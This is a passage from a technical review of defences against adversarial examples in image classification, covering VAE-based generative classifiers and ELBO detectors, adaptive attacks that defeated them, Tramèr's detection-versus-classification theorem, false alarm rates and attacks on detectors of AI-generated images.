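The guarantee also doesn't cover foreign inputs that an attacker alters to look likely. Stopping those requires an upper bound on the score. The same intervals could give one for the ELBO, using the smallest possible squared error and KL term. But whenever a pixel's range overlaps the range of its reconstruction, the smallest possible error for that pixel is zero, so wide ranges would make the bound too high to be useful. The defender would also need the bound to hold for every harmful input, and nobody has a data set of those to train on. Condessa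 and Kolter left this kind of attack to future work.

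## Comparing the ELBO across class labels

The ELBO of an unlabelled image depends mostly on texture, so a defender who thresholds it learns little about whether the classifier's label is right. A model conditioned on the label allows a more specific test. If an attack makes a classifier label a photograph of a cat as "dog", the photograph should still be improbable under a model of dogs.

The same comparison can also replace the classifier. A generative classifier learns p(x|y), the distribution of images within each class, and gets the probability of a label from Bayes' rule:

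p(y|x) = p(x|y) p(y) / Σ p(x|c) p(c)

where the sum runs over all the classes c. Suppose cats and dogs are equally common, and a photograph has a log-likelihood of −2,000 nats under the cat model and −2,006 under the dog model. The odds are then e⁶, or about 403 to 1, in favour of "cat". A perturbation that neither model can reproduce might lower both scores by 367 nats, as in the earlier example, but the odds would stay the same. To change the label, the attacker has to change the difference between the two scores.

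With VAEs, the classifier compares the ELBO or a tighter estimate in place of each log-likelihood, which adds a source of error. Suppose the correct label is "cat" and its true log-likelihood is 6 nats higher than that of "dog". If worse codes from the encoder lower the estimate for "cat" by over 6 nats more than the estimate for "dog", the classifier picks "dog" even though both decoders are accurate.

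### Deep Bayes

Li, Bradshaw and Sharma (2019), in *Are Generative Classifiers More Robust to Adversarial Attacks?*, built a VAE-based generative classifier called deep Bayes. They trained it by maximising the ELBO of images together with their labels. The encoder takes both an image and a label, so the classifier can try out every label in turn:

1. For each label c, the encoder proposes a distribution q(z|x, c), and the classifier draws 10 codes from it.
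2. Each code gets the importance weight p(x, z, c) / q(z|x, c).
3. The logarithm of the average weight is the score for label c, an estimate of log p(x, c).
4. The classifier exponentiates the scores and divides each by their sum, which gives the class probabilities.

Li and colleagues tried several ways of connecting the image, label and code. In the model they called GBZ, which was generally the most robust, one decoder produces the image from the code and another produces the label:

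p(x, z, y) = p(z) p(y|z) p(x|z)

The image decoder in this model never receives the label. In two of the others, GFZ and GFY, it does.

They also proposed three detectors, and set the thresholds so that each rejected 5% of clean training images:

- *Marginal detection* rejects an image if log p(x), computed by summing over all labels, is too low.
- *Logit detection* rejects an image if log p(x, c) is too low for the predicted label c. Each label has its own threshold. This is the direct test for a cat labelled "dog".
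- *Divergence detection* rejects an image if its class probabilities differ too much from the average probabilities for clean images with the same label.

The usual version of divergence detection is called "KL detection" because it measures that difference with a KL divergence. This divergence is unrelated to the KL term of the ELBO. The method doesn't use the latent code or the prior, and it works with any classifier that outputs probabilities.

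On MNIST, PGD with a budget of 0.3 reduced GBZ's accuracy to 29.7% and that of the other three generative models to between 2.3% and 7.4%. The marginal and logit detectors caught attacks of this size, but the distortion was already easy to see.

GFZ and GFY classified fewer than 50% of clean CIFAR-10 photographs correctly, so Li and colleagues reduced the task to telling airplanes from frogs. The generative models then got 89% to 92% right, compared with 97% for an ordinary classifier. Li and colleagues attacked only images that every model had classified correctly. PGD with a budget of 0.05, or about 13/255, reduced accuracy to 83.9% for GBZ and about 68% for the others. With a budget of 0.1, attacks often succeeded, and the marginal and logit detectors failed to detect them even though the changes were visible. Li and colleagues blamed the squared pixel error, which is a poor measure of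 similarity between natural images.

For all ten CIFAR-10 classes, the VAE was trained on features from VGG16, a conventional image classifier, instead of on pixels. This brought clean accuracy to about 90% and improved detection. However, the ELBO then depended on the output of VGG16, which an attacker could fool.

### An early sign of weakness

Li and colleagues did test an attacker who knew about the detector. Their attack combined the classifier's loss with a penalty for exceeding the detection threshold. These are the results for GBZ with logit detection on MNIST, with a budget of 0.2. The last column follows from the other two results:

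| Weight on the penalty | Accuracy under attack | Successful attacks detected | All images misclassified and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35.5% | 90.7% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 44.6% | 69.9% | 17% |
| 1 | 71.2% | 22.4% | 22% |
| 10 | 90.5% | 11.5% | 8% |

They concluded that the attack could not fool the classifier and detector at the same time, since fooling one made it harder to fool the other. However, the attack's most successful setting fooled both on 22% of digits.

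The results for airplanes and frogs were worse. With a budget of 0.1, another model, GBY, was about 30% accurate, and logit detection caught about 1% of the attacks, so nearly 70% must have fooled GBY and escaped detection. Li and colleagues suggested that the attack had found a "hole" where the model's density was wrong.

They also checked whether the defence merely hid its gradients. The gradient-free attack that had broken PixelDefend was much weaker than PGD here, leaving GBZ with 79.0% accuracy on MNIST, so they judged hidden gradients unlikely. But both attacks targeted the classifier's full combined output, so the check could not show whether a different objective would be easier to optimise.

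### What the scores depended on

It was. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-evaluated thirteen published defences, including GBZ with divergence detection. They began by splitting its score for a label c and a code z into four parts:

log p(x|z) + log p(c|z) + log p(z) − log q(z|x, c)

The ELBO has reconstruction, label, prior and posterior terms. Only the label term differed much between classes, so the others nearly cancelled when the classifier compared its scores.

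This is unsurprising given the structure of GBZ. The image decoder doesn't receive the label, and the encoder can produce almost the same codes for every label. If it does, the reconstructions are also almost the same, and the ELBO differs between labels mainly through p(c|z), an ordinary classifier applied to the latent code.

Tramèr and colleagues first found that a much cruder attack, trying a few thousand random perturbations per image, brought accuracy on MNIST below 50%. It worked because the scores varied so much from one set of codes to the next. The model misclassified even a clean digit 5% to 10% of the time. At a 5% error rate, an attacker who submitted the same unaltered image 14 times would have a better than even chance of getting at least one wrong label.

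They then looked for reliable attacks by running PGD on the label term alone and averaging over 100 codes instead of 10 to reduce the noise. Accuracy fell below 5% both on MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, and for the CIFAR-10 model built on VGG features, with a budget of 8/255. Although the attack was not designed to evade the detector, the detector caught only 20% of the MNIST attacks and 10% of the CIFAR-10 attacks.

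Fooling the classifier and detector together was slightly harder. Minimising the detector's divergence directly was slow and failed. It worked better to choose a clean image from another class and perturb the input until the model's decoded label scores matched that image's. This succeeded 99% of the time on CIFAR-10. Matching the other image's VGG features was simpler and succeeded 100% of the time.

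On MNIST, the attacks succeeded with 90% probability over the model's random draws. To test whether randomness explained the other 10%, Tramèr and colleagues fixed the random seed. This raised the success rate to 100% without affecting the model's accuracy.

The ELBO's reconstruction and KL terms contributed almost nothing to the choice of label, so the ELBO can't have been the main source of GBZ's apparent robustness. But these terms made the combined score noisy and hard to optimise, which probably helps explain why standard attacks performed poorly.

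Tramèr and colleagues did not attack the deep Bayes models GFZ and GFY, whose image decoders do receive the label, though these had generally been less robust in the original tests. They also did not attack marginal or logit detection. On CIFAR-10, those detectors would probably have failed too, because they use only the VGG features, which the attack had matched to those of a clean image.

### Analysis by Synthesis

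Using a separate VAE for each class makes the reconstruction term much less likely to cancel, because a decoder trained only on 7s should be bad at drawing a 2. Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) trained ten such VAEs, one per digit, in *Towards the First Adversarially Robust Neural Network Model on MNIST*, and called the resulting classifier Analysis by Synthesis (ABS).

ABS uses the encoders only for training, since an encoder is itself a network that an attacker can fool. To classify an image, ABS tries 8,000 random codes in each VAE, takes the best one and improves it with 50 steps of gradient descent. The score for each class is the ELBO at that code, with the spread fixed and no sampling noise. Across the ten VAEs, one classification requires decoding 80,000 images before the gradient steps begin.

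A final adjustment deals with images that resemble no digit. Bayes' rule uses only the differences between the ten scores, so it can give one class a probability near 1 even when all the scores are very low. ABS therefore adds a small constant to each exponentiated score before dividing by the total. When every score is very low, the constants dominate and the probabilities become nearly equal.

Since the scores depend on Euclidean distances, Schott and colleagues could estimate how far an attacker must move an image to change its label. Let r be the reconstruction error of the clean image under the correct VAE, and d the distance from the clean image to the closest image a wrong VAE can generate. After a perturbation of length ε, the reconstruction error is at most r + ε and the distance to the closest wrong image is at least d − ε.

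If only these distances mattered, the label would be safe as long as r + ε < d − ε, or ε < (d − r)/2. The KL term adds a correction because the correct code z* may lie away from the centre of the prior, while the wrong class could in the worst case have a code exactly at the centre. With s² again the decoder's variance, the condition becomes

ε < (d − r)/2 − s²‖z*‖² / (2(d + r))

For example, a digit with a mean squared error of 0.01 per pixel has a squared distance of 7.84, so r = 2.8. If d = 4.2, the first part is 0.7. If s² = 0.01 and ‖z*‖² = 8, the correction is only about 0.006.

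The average bound over the MNIST test set was 0.690, compared with 0.48 for an earlier method with guarantees. But the ABS bound depends on finding the closest wrong picture. If the search misses it, d is overestimated and the bound is too high. Schott and colleagues thought this error was small, because the latent space is smooth and has few dimensions.

*The attacks.* They ran a large set of attacks and counted an image as correctly classified only if every attack within the budget failed. For comparison, they included a network that Madry and colleagues had trained on adversarial examples, then considered the best defence. They also tested versions of ABS and an ordinary network that turn every pixel black or white before classification:

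| Budget | Ordinary network | Ordinary, black-and-white | Adversarially trained | ABS | ABS, black-and-white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 99.1% | 98.5% | 98.8% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Euclidean length 1.5 | 8% | 3% | 35% | 80% | 39% |
| 0.3 per pixel | 0% | 64% | 88% | 8% | 77% |
| 12 pixels changed | 19% | 38% | 0% | 78% | 82% |

ABS resisted Euclidean attacks far better than the others did, but changes of 0.3 per pixel defeated it almost completely. This fits the distance bound, since changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a Euclidean length of 8.4. The black-and-white version did much better against such changes, but much of the improvement must come from the preprocessing, which raised an ordinary network's accuracy under these attacks from 0% to 64%.

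Many of the successful attacks on ABS produced digits that looked to people like something between the original class and the new one. An attacker gains less by turning a 4 halfway into a 9 than by fooling the model with invisible noise.

The main doubt is whether the attacks were strong enough. The search for codes prevents an attacker from computing exact gradients through ABS, and Schott and colleagues acknowledged that this might give it an unfair advantage. They used estimated gradients, attacks that need only the predicted label, and an attack of their own that repeatedly moves the image 1% of the way towards the best reconstruction from a wrong class. Their own attack left accuracy under Euclidean perturbations at 85%, while two general-purpose attacks reduced it to 83%. Tramèr and colleagues later asked whether their attacks on deep Bayes would also work on ABS, but left this as an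 exercise for readers.

ABS also has trouble with photographs. In a preliminary test on clean CIFAR-10 images, it got only 54% right.

In *Adversarially Robust Classification by Conditional Generative Model Inversion*, Alirezaei and Tasdizen (2022) kept the search but replaced the ten VAEs with one generator that takes the class as an input. They assigned each input to the class for which the generator could produce the closest image from a reasonably likely code. PGD attacks prepared on a substitute network reduced accuracy on MNIST only from 97.5% to 95.8%. However, the attacker started building the substitute from just 160 images, and the experiments covered only MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

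### Reconstructing from the predicted class

A method that needs less computation keeps a conventional classifier and reconstructs the image using only the classifier's evidence for the predicted class. *DARCCC* (Frosst, Sabour and Hinton, 2018) introduced this for capsule networks. A capsule is a group of units whose joint output represents whether something is present and attributes such as its position or slant. The last layer has one capsule per class. The detector zeroes every capsule in that layer except the predicted class's, reconstructs the image from the remaining one, and rejects the input if the reconstruction is too far from it.

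This detector has no prior and no KL term, so it tests only the reconstruction half of the argument. If the network labels an image of a 7 as "2", the reconstruction should look like a 2, which gives a large error. Like the lemma described earlier, the method depends on a link between the label and the reconstruction.

In *Detecting and Diagnosing Adversarial Images with Class-Conditional Capsule Reconstructions*, Qin, Frosst and colleagues (2019) built a stronger attack on it. Each iteration of their reconstructive attack takes one step that raises the classification loss and another that reduces the distance between the image and its reconstruction from the currently predicted class. They tuned the relative weight of the two steps separately for each model and data set.

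They measured the share of all images that were both misclassified and accepted, with a false positive rate of 5%. The budget was 0.3 per pixel for MNIST and 0.1 for the others. The comparison includes two convolutional networks, one reconstructing from the units for the winning class and the other from all the units in the same layer:

| Data set | Capsules, standard PGD | Capsules, reconstructive attack | Convolutional, winning class, reconstructive attack | Convolutional, all units, reconstructive attack |
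|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0% | 37.9% | 87.7% | 70.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 51% | 75.5% | 86.0% | 90.0% |
| SVHN | 68% | 97.5% | 99.5% | 99.9% |

On MNIST, the detector caught every adversarial image from standard PGD, but not when the attack targeted the detector. On SVHN, two-thirds of the images from standard PGD evaded detection, as did nearly all of those from the reconstructive attack.

Using only the winning class improved detection less consistently than the theory suggests. The convolutional network that used this method did slightly better on Fashion-MNIST and SVHN but clearly worse on MNIST. It did better on all three when the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label. On CIFAR-10, where the capsule network classified 92.2% of clean images correctly, reconstructing from the winning capsule also detected attacks better than reconstructing from all capsules.

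Qin and colleagues argue that some of these undetected attacks should not count as failures. Many of the SVHN images altered to attack a capsule network did resemble the target digit. On Fashion-MNIST, attacks could turn ankle boots into sandals or sneakers but rarely into anything else. The objection is fair, but 0.1 per pixel is a large budget, and some of the undetected images still looked like their original class.

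### Why photographs are harder

Deep Bayes, ABS and the capsule detector all worked best on MNIST. In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) trace this pattern to the likelihood itself. They mainly used a version of Glow, which computes exact likelihoods, so a poor encoder or a loose ELBO cannot explain their results. They saw similar behaviour in an improved PixelCNN.

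Using the label does very little to improve a model's likelihood. With ten equally common classes, a model that ignores the label loses at most ln 10, or 2.3 nats per image, out of a total in the thousands. It can easily gain more by modelling grass or sky a little better. This helps explain why generative classifiers can model CIFAR-10 images well but classify them badly. Fetaya and colleagues' basic model had an accuracy of 56.8%. Giving the label extra weight in training raised this to about 84% but made the likelihood slightly worse.

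The same arithmetic undermines the test for a cat labelled "dog". A classifier is 99.999% confident in one of ten labels when that label's score is only about 14 nats above each of the others. (Fetaya and colleagues give the figure as about 6, which is correct in base-10 logarithms.) But the log-likelihoods of clean photographs can differ by thousands of nats, as PixelCNN's scores showed. A logit detector has to accept most of that variation, so it can't detect a drop of 14 nats. An image can therefore have an ordinary likelihood under "dog" even when the classifier is almost certain that it isn't a dog.

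*A counterexample.* Fetaya and colleagues also prove that a nearly perfect generative model can still be easy to fool. Their construction uses balls and shells in many dimensions. Suppose there are 1,000 dimensions and two equally common classes:

- Class A has 99.9% of its points in a thin shell between radius 1 and 1.1, and 0.1% inside the ball of radius 1.
- Class B has one point in a million inside the ball and the rest in a distant shell.

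A point inside the ball is therefore about 1,000 times more likely to belong to A. The model is exact for B, but for A it spreads the probability evenly over the ball of radius 1.1. In 1,000 dimensions, the inner ball makes up about 4 × 10⁻⁴² of that volume, so the model puts almost none of A's probability there and labels the whole inner ball B.

The KL divergence from the true distribution to the model is only about 0.04 nats. Yet an attacker can get the wrong label for almost any point in A, which holds nearly half the data, by moving it inwards by at most 0.1. The move raises the log-likelihood by about 80 nats, so a detector that rejects only low scores accepts the point. A detector that also rejected unusually high scores would stop this attack, because genuine points in the ball are rare. The proof rules out a general guarantee for the usual one-sided test, but doesn't show that real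 images have this geometry.

Fetaya and colleagues supplied some of the missing evidence by attacking Glow with a modified boundary attack, which needs only the model's decisions. The attack starts from a genuine image of the target class and moves towards the image under attack, keeping to inputs that the model mislabels and the detector accepts. It succeeded on every CIFAR-10 image with a perturbation of Euclidean length at most 33/255, but on no MNIST image with one of length at most 1.5. The CIFAR-10 detector was already strict enough to reject 21.4% of clean test images.

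Carlini and Wagner's gradient attack, modified to include the detector, succeeded on at most 6% of the same CIFAR-10 images. Anyone who ran only that attack would have concluded that the defence worked.

Blending two images from different classes shows the difference between the data sets. On MNIST, the likelihood drops between the two originals, and only 0.5% of 1,487 pairs had a path on which the detector accepted every blend. On CIFAR-10, the detector accepted every blend of all 1,179 pairs, and the blends were on average slightly more likely than real photographs. Blending tends to reduce contrast, which raises likelihood, as explained earlier.

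Fetaya and colleagues tested whether harder classification was the cause by putting MNIST digits on CIFAR-10 backgrounds. The model still classified 98% of the images correctly, but blends between classes again had high likelihoods. The varied backgrounds were enough to cause the problem, even when the classes were easy to tell apart. Diffusion classifiers, discussed later, make the same comparison between labels with a much stronger image model.

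### Newer VAE classifiers

Most later designs either try to avoid modelling raw photographs or train the VAE on attacks. Joe, Hwang and Shin (2019), in *Learning to Disentangle Robust and Vulnerable Features for Adversarial Detection*, give each class a VAE with two latent codes, one for features that withstand attack and one for those that attackers exploit. Training alternates between attacking the model, including its detector, and training it to put the resulting images in the second code. At test time, the model labels the image from the first code and rejects it if the density for the second is unusually high. In tests on MNIST, five classes of Fashion-MNIST, and photographs of cats and dogs, they report that attacks could not evade the detector without changing what the image showed.

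*A Robust Adversarial Ensemble with Causal (Feature Interaction) Interpretations for Image Classification* (Zhao, Pisu and colleagues, 2024) again combines a VAE with VGG features, but its VAE also models the original image. This largely solves the problem of low accuracy on clean images. The more robust version reached 92.5% on CIFAR-10 and 70.1% on CIFAR-100, and a deeper version reached 69.4% on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced set of ImageNet photographs. Under a 30-step PGD attack with a budget of 0.05, the model kept over 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

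That last figure is weak evidence of robustness. Zhao and colleagues used only PGD and the fast gradient sign method. They did not try the attack that matches the VGG features of another image, which had broken deep Bayes on CIFAR-10 every time. Their deep Bayes baselines also appeared fairly robust, although Tramèr and colleagues had reduced such a model's accuracy below 5% four years earlier with a budget of 8/255, or about 0.03. Because the evaluation did not expose this known failure in the baselines, it can't rule out the same failure in the new model.

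## Attackers who know what the detector measures

A standard attack only has to make the classifier err. An attacker who knows about an ELBO detector has to do this with an image that the detector accepts. Let S(x) be the negative ELBO of an image x, so that a higher score is more suspicious, and let τ be the detector's threshold. The attacker's problem is then to

maximise Loss(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and S(x + δ) ≤ τ

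where δ is the perturbation, y the true label and ε the perturbation budget. *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) uses the same formulation for malware, where an altered program has to get past both a malware classifier and a detector of altered programs. Its term for attackers who ignore the detector is "oblivious". In practice, attackers often replace the threshold with a penalty, as in Li and colleagues' tests of deep Bayes. They subtract a multiple of S from the loss and try different weights.

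### One more constraint

The detector protects an image only if no perturbation satisfies all the conditions. Adding a condition can only shrink the set of perturbations that do, but a single condition on 3,072 pixel values usually leaves many.

Suppose the gradients of the classification loss and the suspicion score have a cosine of 0.5, so the step that raises the loss fastest also raises the score. The attacker can drop the part of each step that raises the score. The remaining direction still raises the loss at √(1 − 0.5²) = 0.87 of the original rate, so the same increase in loss takes a perturbation about 15% larger. If the gradients are unrelated, keeping the score from rising slows the attack almost not at all. It blocks a small step completely only if the gradients point in exactly the same direction. Even then, most clean images start well below the detection threshold, so the attacker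 can let the score rise for a while.

Separate limits on the reconstruction error and the KL term add a second constraint, and rejecting scores that are too good adds another. The attacker still has thousands of dimensions to move in. The calculation holds only for small steps because real scores are nonlinear, but a differentiable ELBO lets the attacker recompute both gradients after each step. A score that is hard to differentiate, like PixelDefend's, makes solutions harder to find but does not eliminate them.

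Removing them takes something like the lemma on reconstruction error, with its strict link between the classifier's label and the decoded picture.

Using several scores makes a careless attack less likely to succeed. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector that computes two scores from a classifier's layers. Each score was generally most vulnerable to attacks that targeted it directly, so an attack on one could leave the other high. A fair test must therefore attack both together.

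### Copying a clean image's features

Many detectors compute their statistics from a classifier's internal features, h(x). Suppose an attacker alters an image to produce x′, whose features match those of x*, a clean image from another class. Then h(x′) = h(x*), so the classifier gives both images the same label, and every statistic computed from those features has the same value for both. No threshold on such a statistic can reject x′ without also rejecting x*. If the statistic varies smoothly, a close but imperfect match still gives nearly normal values.

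Tramèr and colleagues used this idea against a detector by Roth and colleagues (2019), which adds random noise to an image and rejects it if the classifier's class scores shift too much. Roth and colleagues had reported a detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255. Matching the class scores of a clean image fooled the classifier every time and reduced detection to 17%. The detector still caught some attacks because it also uses the scores of noisy copies, which this attack had not matched. When the attack accounted for the noise, detection fell to 0%, below the false positive rate.

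The detector had learned to recognise properties of standard attacks. Attacks that maximise the loss leave the classifier unusually confident, while those that minimise the change leave the image unusually close to a decision boundary. An adversarial example doesn't need either property. However, Tramèr and colleagues cite evidence that matching another class's scores is hard when the classifier was trained on adversarial examples.

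An attacker who gives an image the latent code of a clean one makes the KL term of the ELBO normal but not the reconstruction error, as in the kitten example. This is a good reason to compute the ELBO on pixels. On CIFAR-10, deep Bayes used a classifier's features instead, which an attacker could match. With a pixel-based ELBO, the attacker also has to reduce the reconstruction error within the same perturbation budget.

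### Ten detectors

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, used MNIST and CIFAR-10 to test ten detectors from seven papers. They gave attackers zero, limited or perfect knowledge of the detector, the three levels described earlier. A limited-knowledge attacker knew how the defender had trained the detector but didn't have the trained parameters or the exact training data.

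Their attack looks for the smallest change, in Euclidean distance, that produces a chosen wrong label. They could therefore measure a detector's protection by how much it increased the size of the change needed.

Six of the ten detectors were much less effective than their designers believed, even against zero-knowledge attackers. Perfect-knowledge attackers defeated all ten. Five detectors gave no extra protection, three gave a little, and two helped only on simple data.

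None of the ten detectors used a VAE, but several measured similar quantities. Principal component analysis (PCA) writes an image as a weighted sum of fixed patterns, ordered by how much the training images vary along each one. Keeping only the leading patterns gives a linear autoencoder like the one in the earlier example, and the rest of the image is the residual. One detector rejected images with too much weight on the late patterns.

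The detector worked against standard attacks on MNIST, but only because of how the data set was made. Pixels near the border of an MNIST image are almost always 0, and standard attacks change them. The last 74 patterns lie mostly on the border and account for less than 10⁻³⁰ of the variance in the training images, so even a tiny change in these patterns is easy to detect. On CIFAR-10, Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between clean and attacked images. They also evaded the MNIST detector by changing only the leading patterns, as the linear example predicts.

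Another defence classified images using only their leading principal components. A small network that used 25 of the 784 components was nearly three times as hard to attack as one that used them all, but almost any ordinary convolutional network was harder to attack than either. Carlini and Wagner also reconstructed images from the leading components, which amounts to purification with a linear autoencoder, and trained a convolutional network on them. This network was no more robust than one trained on the original images.

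The kernel density detector measures how typical an image's features are. Surprisingly, 80% of adversarial examples on CIFAR-10 had a higher density than the clean images they came from. The detector did work against standard attacks on MNIST, and evading it raised the average change to an image from 2.05 to 3.81, enough for people to begin to notice. But the attacker could estimate the density from just 100 training images, and attackers with only their own 5% of the data did equally well.

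The most effective of the ten detectors ran the classifier many times with some units randomly switched off, and rejected an image if the predictions varied too much. It caught 95% of standard attacks on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack failed because the detector still caught 60% of the examples. They then found an objective that was easier to optimise, and succeeded 98% of the time. The change needed on CIFAR-10 images grew about fivefold, to a Euclidean length of 1.1, but remained imperceptible.

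Stopping after the first attack attempt would have made the detector look fairly robust. Estimating the ELBO from random latent codes carries the same risk of overestimating robustness, as work on deep Bayes showed.

### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proves that if computing time doesn't matter, the best detector can withstand perturbations at most twice as large as the best classifier can. Detection may be easier because the detector doesn't need to work out what the original image showed.

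The proof treats the detector and its classifier as one system that either returns a label or rejects the input. The system is robust on a clean image x at distance ε if it meets two conditions:

1. It accepts x and labels it correctly.
2. For every image within ε of x, it either returns the correct label or rejects the image.

The first condition rules out a system that rejects everything. From any system that meets the conditions, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects. Given an input x̂, the classifier runs the system and returns its label if the system accepts x̂. If the system rejects x̂, the classifier searches for an image within ε/2 of x̂ that the system accepts, and returns that image's label. If no such image exists, it guesses.

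Suppose an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. The search can't come up empty, because x itself is within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it. The search may find a different image, x′, but the triangle inequality gives

d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε

The second condition requires the system to label every accepted image within ε of x correctly, so the label of x′ is correct. The new classifier is therefore robust at ε/2 on every image where the system was robust at ε. Similarly, an error-correcting code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

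Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε by rejecting any input within ε/2 of an image that the classifier labels differently. This lowers clean accuracy, because it also rejects clean images on which the classifier is not robust.

*Judging published results.* Tramèr uses the theorem to check whether a detector's reported performance is plausible. If an image counts as a failure whenever any part of the system fails, then

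robust accuracy with detection ≥ 100% − false positive rate − missed attacks − errors on clean images

For example, a classifier might get 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images right, with a detector that rejects 5% of clean images and misses 5% of attacks with a budget of 8/255. If those attacks are the strongest possible, robust accuracy with detection is at least 85%. The theorem then gives a classifier with 85% robust accuracy at 4/255. This would be a record among classifiers trained without extra data, since the best one Tramèr found had about 79%, even though the detection result looks unremarkable.

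Tramèr checked 14 published detectors and found that the reported results for 12 of them implied classifiers far more robust than any then known. One of the 14 was Li and colleagues' deep Bayes, whose CIFAR-10 results implied at least 80% robust accuracy at a perturbation size of 13/255, where the best classifier had 44%. Another detector reportedly withstood changes of Euclidean length 8.9 on MNIST. That is more than the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker allowed changes that large could often replace the image with one of a different digit.

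The most likely explanation is that most of these detectors had been tested only against fixed attacks that weren't designed to evade them. But passing the check is not evidence of robustness. The results of Roth and colleagues' noise detector implied a classifier with a plausible 66% robust accuracy at 4/255, yet the attack described above still defeated the detector.

Results for defences with mathematical guarantees closely match the theorem. On CIFAR-10, one classifier has a guaranteed robust accuracy of 39% for perturbations of up to 4/255, and a detector designed by other researchers has 37% for perturbations of up to 8/255.

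For a neural network, searching for an accepted image is a hard optimisation problem that may have no practical solution. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that a fast, robust detector could exist while every equally robust classifier is too slow to use. Tramèr doubts that this explains the published results. His argument, which is reasonable but not a proof, is that the construction needs no extra training data, whereas lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than lack of computing power. On CIFAR-10, for instance, training on adversarial examples can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images but not on new ones.

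With an ELBO detector, we can purify a rejected image by searching nearby for an image with an acceptable ELBO and classifying that one instead. If the detector is robust to perturbations of up to 8/255, this purification must work against perturbations of up to 4/255, provided the search is perfect.

### False alarms

In the earlier example, where one input in 1,000 was an attack, most alarms were already false. If only one input in 10,000 is an attack, a detector that catches 95% of attacks and rejects 5% of clean images raises 50,090 alarms per million inputs, of which only 95 (0.19%) are real.

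For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.0095%, or one clean image in 10,500. Measuring a rate that low takes a lot of clean data. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, so a detector with this rate would raise about one false alarm on the whole set.

Test sets with equal numbers of clean and attacked images conceal this problem. *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) uses such a set, with a target false positive rate of 2%, and reports precision, the share of alarms that are real. A detector that catches 95% of attacks at that false positive rate has a precision of 98% on a balanced set, but only 0.5% when one input in 10,000 is an attack.

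The false positive rate can also change after deployment, because users submit images that differ from those in the clean test set. For example, in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, Kim, Kim and Woo (2026) generated 1,002 fake faces for a competition and perturbed them by up to 2/255 to fool deepfake detectors. They then tried to build a second detector that would recognise the perturbations.

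Their first version cropped each image in three ways and recorded how the outputs of eight deepfake detectors changed. A classifier trained on these 24 changes had an AUROC of 0.981 and flagged fewer than 0.5% of unperturbed fakes. They then applied ordinary alterations to twenty real photographs. Resaving a photograph as a JPEG produced nearly the same pattern of changes as an attack, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.96. The similarity for noise, blur and rotation stayed below 0.90.

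The competition's test images had unknown histories, so Kim and colleagues estimated their JPEG quality from visible block patterns. The false positive rate was 87.2% for images with an estimated quality below 50 and 6.7% for those at 90 or above. Across the 6,002 images in all quality bands, it was about 27%.

They next measured how far an image's internal features lay from the centres of the classes. With a single layer of features, JPEG images usually scored as more suspicious than attacked ones. Combining five layers gave a perfect AUROC of 1.000 in a pilot with 100 images of each kind, but on the full test set this detector caught none of the 1,002 perturbed faces. They had re-estimated the normal range of features from the larger and more varied data, which made the average distance 6.75 times as large, so the pilot's decision rule no longer applied.

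The version that worked best compared a deepfake detector's output before and after a light smoothing filter, much as MagNet compares predictions before and after reconstruction. With one deepfake detector, this test had an AUROC between 0.81 and 0.98 on uncompressed images from four sources. JPEG compression at quality 80 reduced this to between 0.58 and 0.79, and at quality 70 or below no usable signal remained. Kim and colleagues point out that an attack aimed at that deepfake detector might also evade the test.

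None of these detectors used an ELBO, but the ELBO of a photograph depends largely on fine texture, which JPEG compression changes. A detector that uses a VAE trained on lightly compressed photographs could easily flag heavily compressed ones as attacks.

### Reconstruction error as a test for generated images

Attacks on reconstruction error have recently received the most attention in a different task, telling real photographs from AI-generated images. Detectors for this task are based on the assumption that a generative model reproduces its own images more accurately than real ones, so they treat low error as evidence of a fake, whereas an ELBO detector of adversarial inputs treats high error as suspicious.

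In *Fragile Reconstruction*, Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026) attacked three such detectors. DIRE turns an image into noise with a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise, and then reconstructs the image from that noise. LaRE² adds noise to a compressed version of the image and measures how well the model predicts that noise. AEROBLADE is the closest to the detectors described earlier, because it passes the image through a VAE and measures how different the result looks.

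Each detector was tested on images from four generators, with 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images each time. With a perturbation budget of 8/255, attacks reduced accuracy from high levels to nearly 0% in every case. When the attacker knew neither the detection method nor the generator behind its training data, accuracy was about 50%, no better than guessing, because the detectors put almost every image in the same class.

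AEROBLADE's result is relevant to ELBO detectors because AEROBLADE applies a threshold to the reconstruction error. An accuracy near 0% means that it also misclassified real photographs as generated, so the attack must have lowered the photographs' reconstruction error. An attacker facing an ELBO detector must do the same while also fooling a classifier within the same perturbation budget, which Jiang and colleagues did not test.

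Jiang and colleagues blame the detectors' low robustness on the small size of the clean signal. The attack on DIRE changed the reconstruction residual by about 90% of its original length. After training on attacked images, DIRE's robust accuracy was between 0% and 3.4%, while LaRE² reached 23% to 39% for three generators and 90.3% for the fourth, FLUX. Jiang and colleagues link the higher accuracy for FLUX to the smaller relative change that attacks caused there.

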